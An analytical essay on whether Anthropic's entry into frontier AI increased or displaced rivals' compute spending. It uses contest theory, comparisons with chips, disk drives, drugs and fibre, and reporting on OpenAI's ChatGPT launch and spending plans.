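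Neither economic model fits well with what happens after an AI release. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep competing after one of them takes the lead, and the same data centre can train the next model. If the race has no foreseeable end, a new rival can't shorten the time for which everyone has to pay. That removes the reason for speeding up in Lee and Wilde's model, at least for developers that expect the race to continue indefinitely. A developer has more reason to behave as Lee and Wilde describe if it expects that whichever company automates AI research first will win for good.

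### When entry lowers the total

The analysis so far assumes that the prize, V, is fixed. In practice, an entrant can shrink it by forcing prices down or enlarge it by finding new customers. The Tullock formulas give the change in V needed to alter the result.

| Entrant | The total falls if V shrinks by more than | Incumbents spend more if V grows by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Third firm | 25% | 12.5% |
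| Fourth firm | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| Fifth firm | 6.3% | 17.2% |

Price competition is more likely to lower total spending when the industry already has many firms, because each additional firm adds little to the total. A fifth developer would lower total spending if it reduced the industry's expected profits by just 7 percent. If it raised expected profits by 20 percent, the other four would spend more.

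It is hard to tell which happened with Anthropic, because it may have contributed both to the fall in prices and to the growth of the market for coding agents. V is the profit developers expect from winning, and may depend little on this year's revenue. A developer that hopes to automate most office work could keep spending despite a price war over chatbots.

An entrant that is much more efficient than its rivals can lower the total even if the prize doesn't change. Suppose two equal incumbents face an entrant that needs c dollars to achieve what costs each of them $1. Corchón's solution then gives

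A = 1.25 − 0.5 / c

In the model, when the entrant's costs equal the incumbents' (c = 1), total industry spending rises by $0.75 for every dollar the entrant spends. The increase is $0.54 when the entrant's costs are 70% of the incumbents' (c = 0.7). At c = 0.4 the total doesn't change, because the incumbents cut their budgets by as much as the entrant spends, and below 0.4 the total falls. An entrant whose costs are at least twice the incumbents' stays out of the race.

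A more surprising result comes from the all-pay auction, where the highest spender always wins and everyone pays. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) notes that economists use this auction to model research races as well as lobbying. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) shows that a politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible may do best to exclude those who value the prize most.

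Suppose, for example, that two firms value a prize at 50 and 48. If either firm's bid were predictable, its rival would spend slightly more and win, so each varies its bid at random. On average they spend 24 and 23, for a total of 47. Now a firm that values the prize at 100 enters. The firm that values it at 48 drops out. The firm that values it at 50 knows that the newcomer can always outbid it, so it spends nothing half the time, and its average falls to 12.5. The newcomer never needs to spend more than 50 and averages 25. Total spending therefore falls from 47 to 37.5, which puts A at −0.38.

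The result is different when the same three firms compete in a Tullock contest, where the newcomer raises total spending from 24.5 to 39.3 and A is 0.62. A firm with a poor chance of winning still spends something, because in this contest it can win while spending less than its rival.

The exclusion result also requires each firm to know how much the prize is worth to every firm, which *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* explicitly assumes. The result can fail when contestants have private information. In the model in *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (2022), the organiser picks who may compete, and those admitted infer that their competitors must be good. This discourages all of them, and the organiser gets the most effort by admitting everybody.

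AI development is closer to the Tullock contest, because a larger budget clearly helps but doesn't determine who wins. Anthropic, for example, overtook OpenAI in reported revenue during 2026 despite starting the year with less compute. A negative A for Anthropic would therefore most likely have to come from lower prices or a large efficiency advantage.

### Close rivals and growing markets

Competition can also affect research differently depending on how close the firms are in technology. *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell and colleagues, develops this idea and predicts an inverted U, in which research first increases with competition and then decreases.

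In one economic model, each industry has two firms, and neither can get more than one step ahead. Suppose a leader earns 10, a laggard earns 0, and two level firms earn 4 each. A level firm then gains 6 by innovating, and a laggard gains 4 by catching up. If tougher competition cuts level firms' earnings to 1 each, getting ahead is worth 9 and catching up is worth only 1. Level firms therefore do more research to escape the competition, while laggards do less because catching up would bring them little profit.

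When competition is weak, rival firms are level with each other much of the time, so tougher competition raises total research by making level firms try harder to get ahead. But one of them then pulls ahead sooner, and more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged laggard. Beyond some point, the laggards' reluctance to do research outweighs the level firms' extra effort, and total research falls.

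Frontier AI looks more like the level case. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes leadership in the industry as unusually unstable, because a developer loses much of its economic value quickly if it pauses. If Anthropic made price competition tougher among developers that were nearly level, the model predicts that they would spend more to get ahead, while a developer further behind, such as Meta during part of this period, would spend less. The Tullock contest misses this increase because a firm in it can't earn anything by drawing level.

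Two things limit how far the inverted U applies here. Aghion and colleagues measure competition by profit margins, not by the number of firms, so a new developer matters in their model only to the extent that it lowers margins. They also measure innovation by patents. *Measuring Innovation with Patents when Patenting is Strategic* (Lee, 2017) models firms that decide separately whether to invent and whether to patent. As the threat of competition grows, patenting follows an inverted U, but innovative effort falls before it rises. A pattern in patents therefore may not hold for spending, including spending on compute.

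John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) examines why some industries keep only a few large firms however much they grow. In most industries, a larger market has room for more firms. But where customers choose mainly by quality, and firms can improve quality by spending on research or advertising, a larger market makes it worthwhile for existing firms to spend more. The cost of competing rises with the market, and the number of firms hardly changes. Sutton calls these costs endogenous, because firms choose them in competition with each other, and sunk, because firms can't recover them.

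Under Corchón's entry condition, firms join a Tullock contest if they expect to earn at least as much as they could elsewhere. If they could earn 5 elsewhere and the prize is 100, four firms take part with an expected profit of 6.25 each, and a fifth stays out because it would earn only 4. If the prize grows to 1,000 and the alternative still pays 5, there is room for 14 firms. If the cost of taking part also grows tenfold, to 50, as in Sutton's industries, there is still room for only four firms, but they spend 750 in total instead of 75.

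The growth in spending then comes from the growth of the market, and would have happened with any four companies. If another company would have taken Anthropic's place on the same scale, A is zero. Without a replacement, the remaining three would have spent 667 instead of 750, or 11 percent less. In such an industry, an entrant could affect total spending mainly by convincing everyone that the market is larger than they thought.

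Sutton's theory fits frontier AI fairly well. Customers pay for more capable models, developers make models more capable by spending on compute, and the cost of staying at the frontier has risen with the revenue that developers expect. The theory is little help in predicting timing, however, because it describes where an industry settles once firms have had time to enter and leave.

### Models of AI developers

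*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, covers how careful developers are, not how much they spend. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and then chooses its level of safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety the winner has chosen, the more likely a disaster becomes.

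Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.3. Another has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.3, for a score of 0.4. The second team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent, compared with 40 percent if the more careful team had won. Each team therefore has a reason to set its safety level slightly below its rivals'.

According to *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams can make disaster more likely, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. Greater hostility between teams, or more information about one another, can also raise the risk. But the model contains no budgets and gives teams no way to buy capability. It is relevant to whether more competitors make the race more dangerous, but it can't show that Anthropic made the race more expensive.

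*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models spending on capability as part of a study of whether AI will run on renewable energy. It compares a single developer with two competing developers that first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. In the model, competition weakens each developer's incentive to expand capability because the developers share the market and because revenue rises more slowly with capability when both are expanding. Each developer then cares more about the cost of energy and is more likely to stop short of the frontier.

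This happens only in a medium-sized market. A small market doesn't have enough revenue for two developers, so only one remains. In a large market, both go to the frontier regardless. In one of Gui and Dai's numerical cases, the large-market result begins at a market potential of $170.5 billion. They call this plausible because AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, but the comparison is loose because investment isn't revenue.

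Gui and Dai focus on each developer's choice and don't draw a conclusion about the total, but one follows from their formula for compute. A developer that aims for capability x needs compute equal to x raised to the power 1 + α, where α is zero or more. In the large market, both developers go to the frontier and together use twice as much compute as one would, so A is 1. In a medium-sized market, competition can make each developer aim lower and still increase the total. With α = 1, two equal developers use less compute than a monopolist at the frontier only if each stops below about 71 percent of the frontier level.

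Zhang and Zhang's economic model seems at first to support strong crowding in. Customers compare AI models, so when one developer improves its model, the others' models lose value even though they work as well as before. A leader that stops investing falls behind, and its model loses value faster when there are more competitors. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place.

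The equations imply less crowding in than the name suggests. To hold its position, a developer must invest at least a certain fraction of its revenue. Ignoring ordinary wear and tear, that fraction is proportional to

1 + θ(1 − 1/N)

where N is the number of developers and θ is how strongly customers respond to differences in capability. If θ is 2, a fifth developer raises the expression from 2.5 to 2.6, or by 4 percent. But if total revenue doesn't change, each of the four incumbents also loses a fifth of its revenue to the newcomer. In dollars, the minimum it has to invest falls by about 17 percent. The minimum for the whole industry rises by 4 percent, which gives the fifth developer an A of 0.19.

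Beyond this minimum, the value to a developer of making its model slightly better is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is its market share. With N equal developers, this is (N − 1) / N², the same expression as for each firm's spending in the Tullock contest. The value falls by about 15 percent when a fifth developer joins four others. The expressions match because, at equal prices, Zhang and Zhang divide the market much as Tullock divides the prize.

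In this model, growth in the market could raise the incumbents' spending. Zhang and Zhang argue that when AI gets cheaper, customers build agents that use so much more of it that their total bill goes up. If so, an entrant that pushes prices down would increase the revenue available to all developers. With θ at 2, the fifth developer would have to enlarge the market by about 20 percent for the other four to need to invest as much as they did before it entered.

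## What happened to spending in other industries

In economic models, a new competitor can raise or lower its rivals' spending, so evidence from other industries helps show which effect is more common. PC processors are the closest parallel to frontier AI. Intel and AMD dominated the market, each held the lead at times, and chip performance doubled about every seven quarters.

### Intel with and without AMD

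*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimates what Intel would have done if AMD had never existed, which is the same kind of counterfactual as a world without Anthropic. It uses quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on prices, production costs, market shares, chip speeds and research budgets, and surveys of the processors people already owned.

In their model, each firm chooses a price and a research budget every quarter. If its research succeeds, its chip improves by 20 percent, and if not, the chip stays the same. A firm with the best chip that spends x on research succeeds with probability

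a·x / (1 + a·x)

where a measures how efficient its research is. A firm that is behind has a higher a, because it can learn from the leader. Customers then decide whether to buy a new chip or keep the old one, knowing that better and cheaper chips are coming.

Processors hardly wear out, so both firms also compete with the chips they have already sold. In 2004, 82 percent of PC purchases replaced an older machine. Even a monopolist therefore has to keep improving its product, whereas in the Tullock contest a firm without rivals spends nothing.

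Goettler and Gordon set the model's seven main parameters to match 15 features of the data, such as average prices and rates of innovation, as closely as possible. They then simulated the industry 10,000 times with AMD, without it, and with a rival identical to Intel.

| | Intel alone | Intel and AMD | Intel and an equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which the best chip improves | 62.4% | 59.9% | 50.1% |
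| Average price | $297 | $194 | $147 |
| Research per firm, per quarter | $1,672 million | $830 million | $652 million |
| Total research, per quarter | $1,672 million | $1,660 million | $1,304 million |
| Additionality ratio (A) | – | About 0 | −0.56 |

The last two rows are calculations from the published figures and depend on how those figures are read. Goettler and Gordon label the $830 million and $652 million as investment by the whole industry, which would mean that AMD's presence cut total research by half. Their formula rules this out. Intel's a is 0.001 when x is in millions of dollars. If two equal firms invested only $652 million between them, they could improve the best chip in at most about 43 percent of quarters, but in the simulations they do so in 50 percent. The figures make sense if they are averages per firm.

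On that reading, almost every dollar AMD spent on research replaced a dollar Intel would have spent. Innovation would still have been 4.2 percent faster without AMD, because Intel would have spent all the money on improving the best chip and none on catching up. A rival as strong as Intel would have halved the price and lowered total research by 22 percent. Anthropic is more like this equal rival than like AMD, whose market share never rose above 22 percent even when it had the faster chip.

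Several differences between processors and AI make a negative A less likely for Anthropic. The most important is growth. In Goettler and Gordon's model, first-time buyers add only 2.6 percent to the market each quarter. They found that if these buyers arrived fast enough, two firms would innovate more than one, because a monopolist could sell to them without persuading existing customers to upgrade. Anthropic has been gaining large customers far faster than 2.6 percent a quarter. Two firms also innovate more than one when customers care a lot about quality and little about price, which is probably true of many businesses that buy coding agents.

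AI customers mostly pay for each use, so selling more today doesn't reduce a developer's demand next year. One of the simulations comes closer to this by having firms ignore the effect of current sales on future demand. Doubling the per-firm figure again gives total research of $912 million a quarter with AMD, compared with $787 million without it. If AMD accounts for a fifth of the research, roughly its share in the data, A is about 0.7. But when Goettler and Gordon made chips lose quality faster, innovation fell more with two firms than with one, so a less durable product doesn't always favour competition.

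How easily rivals copy each other also matters. If a lagging firm learned only 40 percent as much from the leader as the data imply, two equal firms would innovate 11 percent faster than a monopolist. If the lagging firm learned nothing, it would eventually give up. AI methods spread quickly as researchers publish and change employers, which makes a lead less valuable and crowding out more likely.

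The study's main weakness is that AMD was present in every quarter of the data, so the result without AMD comes entirely from the model. The model leaves out entry and exit, lets each firm sell only one product, and assumes that a better chip doesn't make the next one easier to design. AI developers, by contrast, expect their models to speed up their own research, which gives those close to the lead a stronger reason to spend. Lower prices also don't necessarily limit Anthropic's budget as they limit Intel's in the model, because Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with capital as well as chips.

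### From a dozen disk-drive makers to three

The hard disk drive industry went from about a dozen global manufacturers to three within 20 years, so it provides evidence on larger numbers of firms. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) estimated a model using the industry's history from 1996 to 2016 and found that innovation rises with the first few firms and then levels off. This pattern varied over time and with firms' productivity.

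If the plateau means that each firm's research stays the same when another enters, A is about 1, but if it means that the industry's total stays the same, A is about 0. In both cases, later entrants matter less than the first rival, as in the Tullock contest.

In a 2016 draft, Igami and Uetake concluded from the model that regulators should stop mergers once five or fewer firms remain, but Igami endorsed a limit of three in a later seminar abstract. AI has five large frontier developers, so the first limit would apply to it but the second would not. Lecture notes on *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* list a small sample, a changing environment and the possibility of several equilibria as the main difficulties in this kind of work.

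Disk-drive makers resemble AI developers in that there were few of them and their products quickly became outdated. But the number of firms fell largely through mergers, in which the buyer can keep the other firm's engineers and factories. The comparable case for Anthropic is one in which its founders stayed at OpenAI and spent OpenAI's money. Disk-drive makers also had no prospect of a product that could take over their research.

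### Whether drug companies raced to invest

Another way to look for a race is to check whether firms' budgets rise and fall together. *Racing to Invest?*, a 1994 working paper by Cockburn and Henderson, used internal data on individual research programmes at ten major pharmaceutical companies to test whether each company raised its spending in response to its rivals. A company might do so if the first to find a drug took the whole market.

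Companies' research budgets can move together even if the companies ignore each other. If biologists discover a new cause of high blood pressure, several companies may start looking for drugs that act on it. Cockburn and Henderson allowed for such shared causes and found that the remaining correlation between companies' research spending was weak. Studies of AI spending need a similar correction for the success of ChatGPT, which could have led several developers to spend more even if they weren't reacting to each other's budgets.

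Cockburn and Henderson also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research went well. In a race for a single prize, a rival's success should leave less to discover. They concluded that companies were learning from each other, and that theories of the most wasteful kinds of race probably did not describe the industry well.

Cockburn and Henderson acknowledge that a weak correlation doesn't prove that companies ignored their rivals. Suppose a rival's new programme leads one company to spend $10 million more and another to spend $10 million less. Both have reacted strongly, but the average reaction is zero. The data come from established companies, so they show how incumbents responded to each other, not to a newcomer. Cockburn and Henderson received funding from the Sloan Foundation and four pharmaceutical companies.

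Drug companies, like AI developers, spend heavily on research with uncertain results. But a patent can protect a successful drug for years, while a rival may surpass a leading AI model within months. An AI developer therefore has less time to earn back its spending but more chances to retake the lead. Drug research is also slower, so a company may not know for years whether it needs to respond to a rival's programme.

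### Learning from rivals and losing customers to them

A rival's research can help a company by producing ideas the company can use, or hurt it by producing better products that take its customers. *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) distinguishes the two effects by measuring separately how close companies are in technology and in the products they sell.

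The first measure compares the shares of each company's patents that fall into different fields. If company i's shares form the list T_i and company j's form T_j, their closeness is

(T_i · T_j) / (|T_i| |T_j|)

The dot means multiplying the two companies' shares in each field and adding the products, and |T| is the square root of the sum of a company's squared shares. Closeness is 1 for companies with the same mix of patents and 0 for companies with no fields in common. If one company has 80 percent of its patents in chips and 20 percent in software, and another has 60 and 40 percent, their closeness is 0.94. The second measure applies the same formula to each company's shares of sales in different industries. If one of these companies sells only phones and the other only cars, they are close in technology but don't compete for customers.

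For each company, the method then adds up other companies' accumulated research spending twice, weighted once by closeness in technology and once by closeness in products. This lets it estimate the two effects separately.

Strong demand can lead competitors to spend more at the same time, so Bloom and colleagues also used changes in US federal and state tax incentives for research. If a company changes its research budget after a tax credit makes research cheaper in a state where its rivals have laboratories, the rivals' spending is a likely cause. This comes closer to measuring an entrant's effect on its rivals (ΔR) than comparing budgets would.

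Bloom and colleagues found that the benefits of shared knowledge outweighed the losses from business stealing. The return to society from research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and increased the number of companies from 705 to 1,985. It estimated a return of 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the company.

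These returns don't show whether companies spend more on research when their rivals do. Lucking and colleagues found somewhat stronger evidence than the earlier study that companies do, meaning that their research budgets are strategic complements. This is the best support for crowding in among the studies covered here.

Even if existing developers spend more in response to a new rival, their increases may add only modestly to the total. Suppose four equal developers each raise their budgets by 1 percent when their rivals' combined spending rises by 10 percent. If a fifth equal developer enters, each of the original four has four rivals instead of three and ends up spending about 3 percent more. A is then about 1.1. The assumed response does not come from either study.

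Both studies use data from American companies with patents and public accounts, and average the results over many industries. OpenAI and Anthropic were private for most of their history and protect much of their work through secrecy. They also use similar methods and sell to many of the same customers, so each company's research both helps and hurts the other. The studies measure the effect of more research by existing competitors, while an entrant also competes for staff, capital and chips.

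The high return to society includes gains such as higher productivity but not the risks that led Anthropic's founders to worry about a race, so it does not show that more AI spending is good, either.

### The American fibre boom

The boom in long-distance fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s is a useful comparison because investment collapsed afterwards. AT&T, MCI (part of WorldCom from 1998) and Sprint already had national fibre networks when Congress opened American telephone markets to more competition in 1996. Qwest, Level 3 and Williams then built new networks, each more than 15,000 miles long.

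The builders expected enormous demand. WorldCom executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean nearly 2,000 times as much traffic after three years. AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year, which would mean only eight times as much.

Some established companies responded by buying capacity from an entrant. WorldCom, GTE and Frontier bought strands of fibre in the cables Qwest was laying, and their payments covered much of its construction costs. Where these companies would otherwise have built their own cables, Qwest's spending replaced theirs. AT&T responded to the changing market by moving into cable television. It spent around $100 billion on TCI and MediaOne, but most of that money bought existing networks.

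The entrants borrowed heavily to build, and equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products. When demand fell short and prices collapsed, many companies couldn't repay their debts. Global Crossing, which built undersea and land cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Williams's telecoms business followed in April, and WorldCom in July with about $41 billion.

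Capital expenditure by American telecoms companies roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. WorldCom's accounts exaggerated the boom because the company recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment.

Some of the entrants' building only brought forward investment that would have happened later anyway. Level 3 survived and later bought the networks of Williams and Global Crossing, so it didn't have to lay all those cables itself. But some of the building was investment that would not otherwise have happened. Several companies laid cables along similar routes, and new equipment let each strand carry far more traffic, so many strands went unused for years. The fall in investment doesn't show how much of the building was extra and how much was early, since a recession and tighter credit would have reduced investment anyway. Entry probably raised spending over the whole cycle,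 but by less than the boom years alone suggest.

AI developers also commit huge sums before they know how much customers will buy, and get some of their financing from suppliers. Suppliers that own shares in a developer have more to gain from its growth than a lender does, so they may support it for longer.

Fibre cables and AI chips differ more as assets. A cable can wait years for customers, and its owner can connect better equipment when they arrive. AI chips' cost-effectiveness is rising 30 percent a year, so after a chip had sat idle for three years, its original price would buy about 2.2 times as much computing power. Compared with fibre, more of any excess spending on chips would therefore add to the total, and less would be spending brought forward. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value than the chips.

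AI developers may also keep building when sales disappoint, because a developer that expects AI to speed up its own research can use spare chips for that research. A fibre company needed customer traffic to justify another cable.

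## Whether OpenAI, Google and others spent more because of Anthropic

Studies of other industries can't show how OpenAI or Google responded to Anthropic in particular. Their product launches, spending plans and explanations to investors are more direct evidence. The claim that Anthropic crowded in a rival's spending rests on four premises:

- The rival noticed Anthropic.
- It feared losing ground to Anthropic if it did not respond.
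- It could spend more, because it had the money and could get the chips.
- It would not have spent the same amount anyway, whether because of another competitor or because its customers wanted more.

The claim fails if any one of these premises is false. It is easiest to document that rivals noticed Anthropic and feared it, because their employees talk to journalists about this. The last premise is much harder to establish, because frontier developers have several rivals at once. Suppose OpenAI raises its budget by 10 units after Google and Anthropic both release better models. If Google's release alone would have led to an increase of 9, Anthropic caused an increase of only 1, however often OpenAI's managers talked about Anthropic.

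A rival can also respond without immediately increasing its total budget, by releasing a product sooner or moving staff and chips between projects.

### The launch of ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Sam Altman told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. This account is from *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. Reuters suggests that the generative AI boom might have arrived later without the companies' rivalry.

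The rumours were accurate. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning*. He told Perrigo that he suspected this was the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut". NDTV reported that he gave the same reason on a podcast in 2026, when he spoke of an "arms race". If Reuters is right, holding Claude back did not prevent the race, because a rumour that the model existed was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

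In February 2023, Forbes reported other reasons for the launch of ChatGPT, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI had nearly not released the chatbot, and Greg Brockman told the magazine that nobody at the company had been "that enamored by it". OpenAI had shelved it in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products. The company changed its mind in November, after those products had failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made AI popular.

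The Atlantic reported the rumours about Anthropic in November 2023, before the Reuters article. It also reported that OpenAI expected little from the launch of ChatGPT. Employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to the extract in Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

These accounts are compatible. The failure of the specialised products may explain why OpenAI returned to the chatbot, and the rumours may explain why it moved so quickly. Brockman had little reason to credit a competitor in public. Reuters's sources spoke while both companies were preparing to list their shares, and some of them may also have been sources for The Atlantic. Still, two news organisations have reported the same sequence, so OpenAI probably did fear that Anthropic would launch first.

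OpenAI had no reason to order large amounts of compute before launching ChatGPT, because it had already trained the model and expected at most 100,000 users. The extra spending came later, after OpenAI, its investors and its competitors saw how the public responded. Anthropic influenced that spending through its effect on the launch date.

### How many months the launch could have moved the boom

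Reuters reports that OpenAI officials at one point considered releasing a chat-based assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, so the rumours about Anthropic may have brought the chatbot's launch forward by about three and a half months.

The gap could have been shorter, because OpenAI had two chat projects under way, a "super-assistant" and a separate interface that co-founder John Schulman was working on, and either might have been ready before GPT-4. Another company might also have succeeded first. Character.AI had opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, and Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, that it had kept from general release. The gap could have been longer if OpenAI had stuck to specialised products and released GPT-4 only to software developers.

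The earlier formula for turning a shortfall into a delay also works in reverse. If the frontier developers' total spending triples each year, a delay of m months lowers it on any given date by a fraction

1 − 3^(−m/12)

| Delay | Shortfall on any given date |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% |
| 3.5 months | 27% |
| 6 months | 42% |

Anthropic had about 19 percent of the five largest developers' compute at the end of 2025. If a delay of three and a half months had persisted until then, the early launch of ChatGPT would have changed that total by more than all the compute Anthropic was using.

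The delay would probably have shrunk over those three years. Chip makers could not keep up with orders in 2023, so a later boom would have faced less of a shortage and could have caught up. Some of the money was also already coming before the launch, since Microsoft was discussing a larger investment in OpenAI in October 2022. If only one month of the delay had remained by the end of 2025, the shortfall would have been 9 percent. This spending would also have come early rather than permanently raising the total, unless the launch date changed how fast budgets grew afterwards.

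In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, the following March and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. It feared competition from OpenAI, and would have feared it just as much if ChatGPT had launched in March 2023. Anthropic may have changed the timing of Google's response too, but there is little sign that it changed the size.

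### OpenAI's spending plans

OpenAI has since given investors several different figures for its future spending. In November 2025 an investor asked Altman how a company with $13 billion in revenue could make $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. By February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, according to Futurism. A July presentation raised this to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

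The latest available figure for OpenAI's signed contracts is $730.4 billion, from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (November 2026). AIStockWire is a small website that tracks compute contracts.

| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Commitments over about eight years |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute spending by 2030 |
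| July 2026 | $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| November 2026 | $730.4 billion | Signed contracts at face value, some running past 2030 |

The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion exaggerates how much OpenAI cut its plans. Altman had described the larger sum as commitments over about eight years. Spread evenly, that is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion over the first five years. The five-year total would be lower if spending rose over time. Futurism attributes the lower figure to investors' unease about huge spending plans and doesn't mention a change in OpenAI's view of its competitors.

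The signed contracts are hard to compare with the other figures. AIStockWire counts capped contracts at their maximum value, and OpenAI publishes no accounts to check the total against. For Anthropic, the site counts $671.5 billion, below the $900.9 billion of commitments in the company's filing.

The increase of $256 billion between February and July is the one most likely to have been a response to Anthropic. It came as Anthropic's reported revenue overtook OpenAI's, although part of it may be due to a broader definition that covers infrastructure as well as compute. OpenAI's sales were also growing faster than planned. It expected 2026 revenue of $36 billion, up from an earlier target of $30 billion, and new models raised its annualised revenue by around 20 percent in July, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*.

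Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI also lowered its forecast cash burn for 2026 to 2030, from $305 billion in May to $278 billion. If fear of Anthropic had been the main reason for a bigger plan, OpenAI would more likely have accepted bigger losses to pay for it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the May forecast may have included a different amount of compute.

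OpenAI also can't pay for the plan itself. It forecast $840 billion in revenue over the five years, which is less than its planned spending on compute alone. Other spending adds $262 billion. The $122 billion it raised in March 2026 would run out by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. OpenAI's autumn funding round then fell well short of its target, so some of the planned spending may never happen.

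Even if Anthropic had caused the entire increase and OpenAI spent all of it, OpenAI's extra spending would be smaller than Anthropic's own. Spread over five years, $256 billion is about $51 billion a year. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, so OpenAI would add about 72 cents for each dollar Anthropic spends. If no other rival reacted, the additionality ratio would be about 1.7. It would be about 1.2 if Anthropic caused a quarter of the increase, an illustrative assumption.

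### Which competitor OpenAI was responding to

In December 2025 Altman declared his own "code red" and told employees to concentrate on ChatGPT and delay other projects. Futurism names no single competitor as the cause, but most reports at the time pointed to Google, whose Gemini 3 model had come out two weeks earlier and scored higher than OpenAI's models on several tests.

Google was a more obvious threat to ChatGPT than Anthropic was, because Anthropic had few consumers. The Information reported Amodei as saying that Anthropic sold to businesses and so had to "worry less about this back-and-forth" between developers competing for consumers. He was promoting his company's strategy, but Claude's consumer traffic in 2025 was indeed a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's.

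The "code red" is therefore little evidence that Anthropic led others to spend more. It also changed OpenAI's priorities more clearly than its budget, since Altman took staff off other projects. The next spending figure investors heard, in February, was lower than the one before.

Anthropic had a clearer influence on OpenAI's coding business. Reuters reports that after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025, OpenAI moved more resources into its own coding agent, Codex, and focused more on business software. OpenAI's executives described Anthropic's rise as a "wake-up call", according to Quartz.

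It is less clear that the shift raised OpenAI's spending. Moving engineers and chips to Codex from other projects doesn't change total spending at first. But coding agents use so much compute that OpenAI would need more of it if Codex succeeded. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Codex had three million weekly users by April 2026, up from two million less than a month earlier.

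OpenAI would probably have started selling coding agents without Anthropic. It released the first version of its Codex agent in the spring of 2025, a few months after Anthropic's first preview of Claude Code. Large numbers of programmers were already paying for GitHub Copilot and Cursor, so OpenAI had other evidence of demand. Anthropic's success may still have persuaded OpenAI to invest more in Codex sooner.

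### The April 2026 investor memo

OpenAI compared its compute with Anthropic's in detail in an April 2026 memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim, who reviewed the memo, reports the following figures for data-centre capacity. The Anthropic figures are OpenAI's estimates.

| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | – |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
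| 2026 | – | 3–4 GW |
| 2027 | – | 7–8 GW |

OpenAI had identified more than 8 of the 30 gigawatts of capacity it aimed to have by 2030. A source told Kim that the company could see where another 14 gigawatts would come from. OpenAI told investors that its lead was growing and that this mattered because a shortage of compute now limited what AI companies could sell.

The memo shows that OpenAI was watching Anthropic closely, but it isn't good evidence of an arms race. OpenAI told investors that it was ahead in compute, not that it feared falling behind, and presented its heavy spending as an advantage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*, the memo was probably a response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a powerful model released only to selected partners. That may explain the memo's timing, but not why OpenAI planned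 so much compute.

Altman had already spoken of commitments for about 30 gigawatts in October 2025, when he put their price at $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of that year to more than $30 billion by the time of the memo a few months later, but OpenAI's long-term capacity target did not change.

OpenAI's growth rate also shows no clear response to Anthropic becoming a more serious rival. Its capacity tripled in 2024, when Anthropic was still a small competitor, and slightly more than tripled in 2025. Its planned compute budget for 2026, about $50 billion, is again roughly three times the previous year's, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI might still have slowed down without competition, since tripling becomes harder as a company gets larger.

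In the same week as the memo, OpenAI paused a data-centre project in the United Kingdom because of energy costs and regulation, The Decoder reports. This suggests that cost still affected its plans, however strongly it felt about Anthropic.

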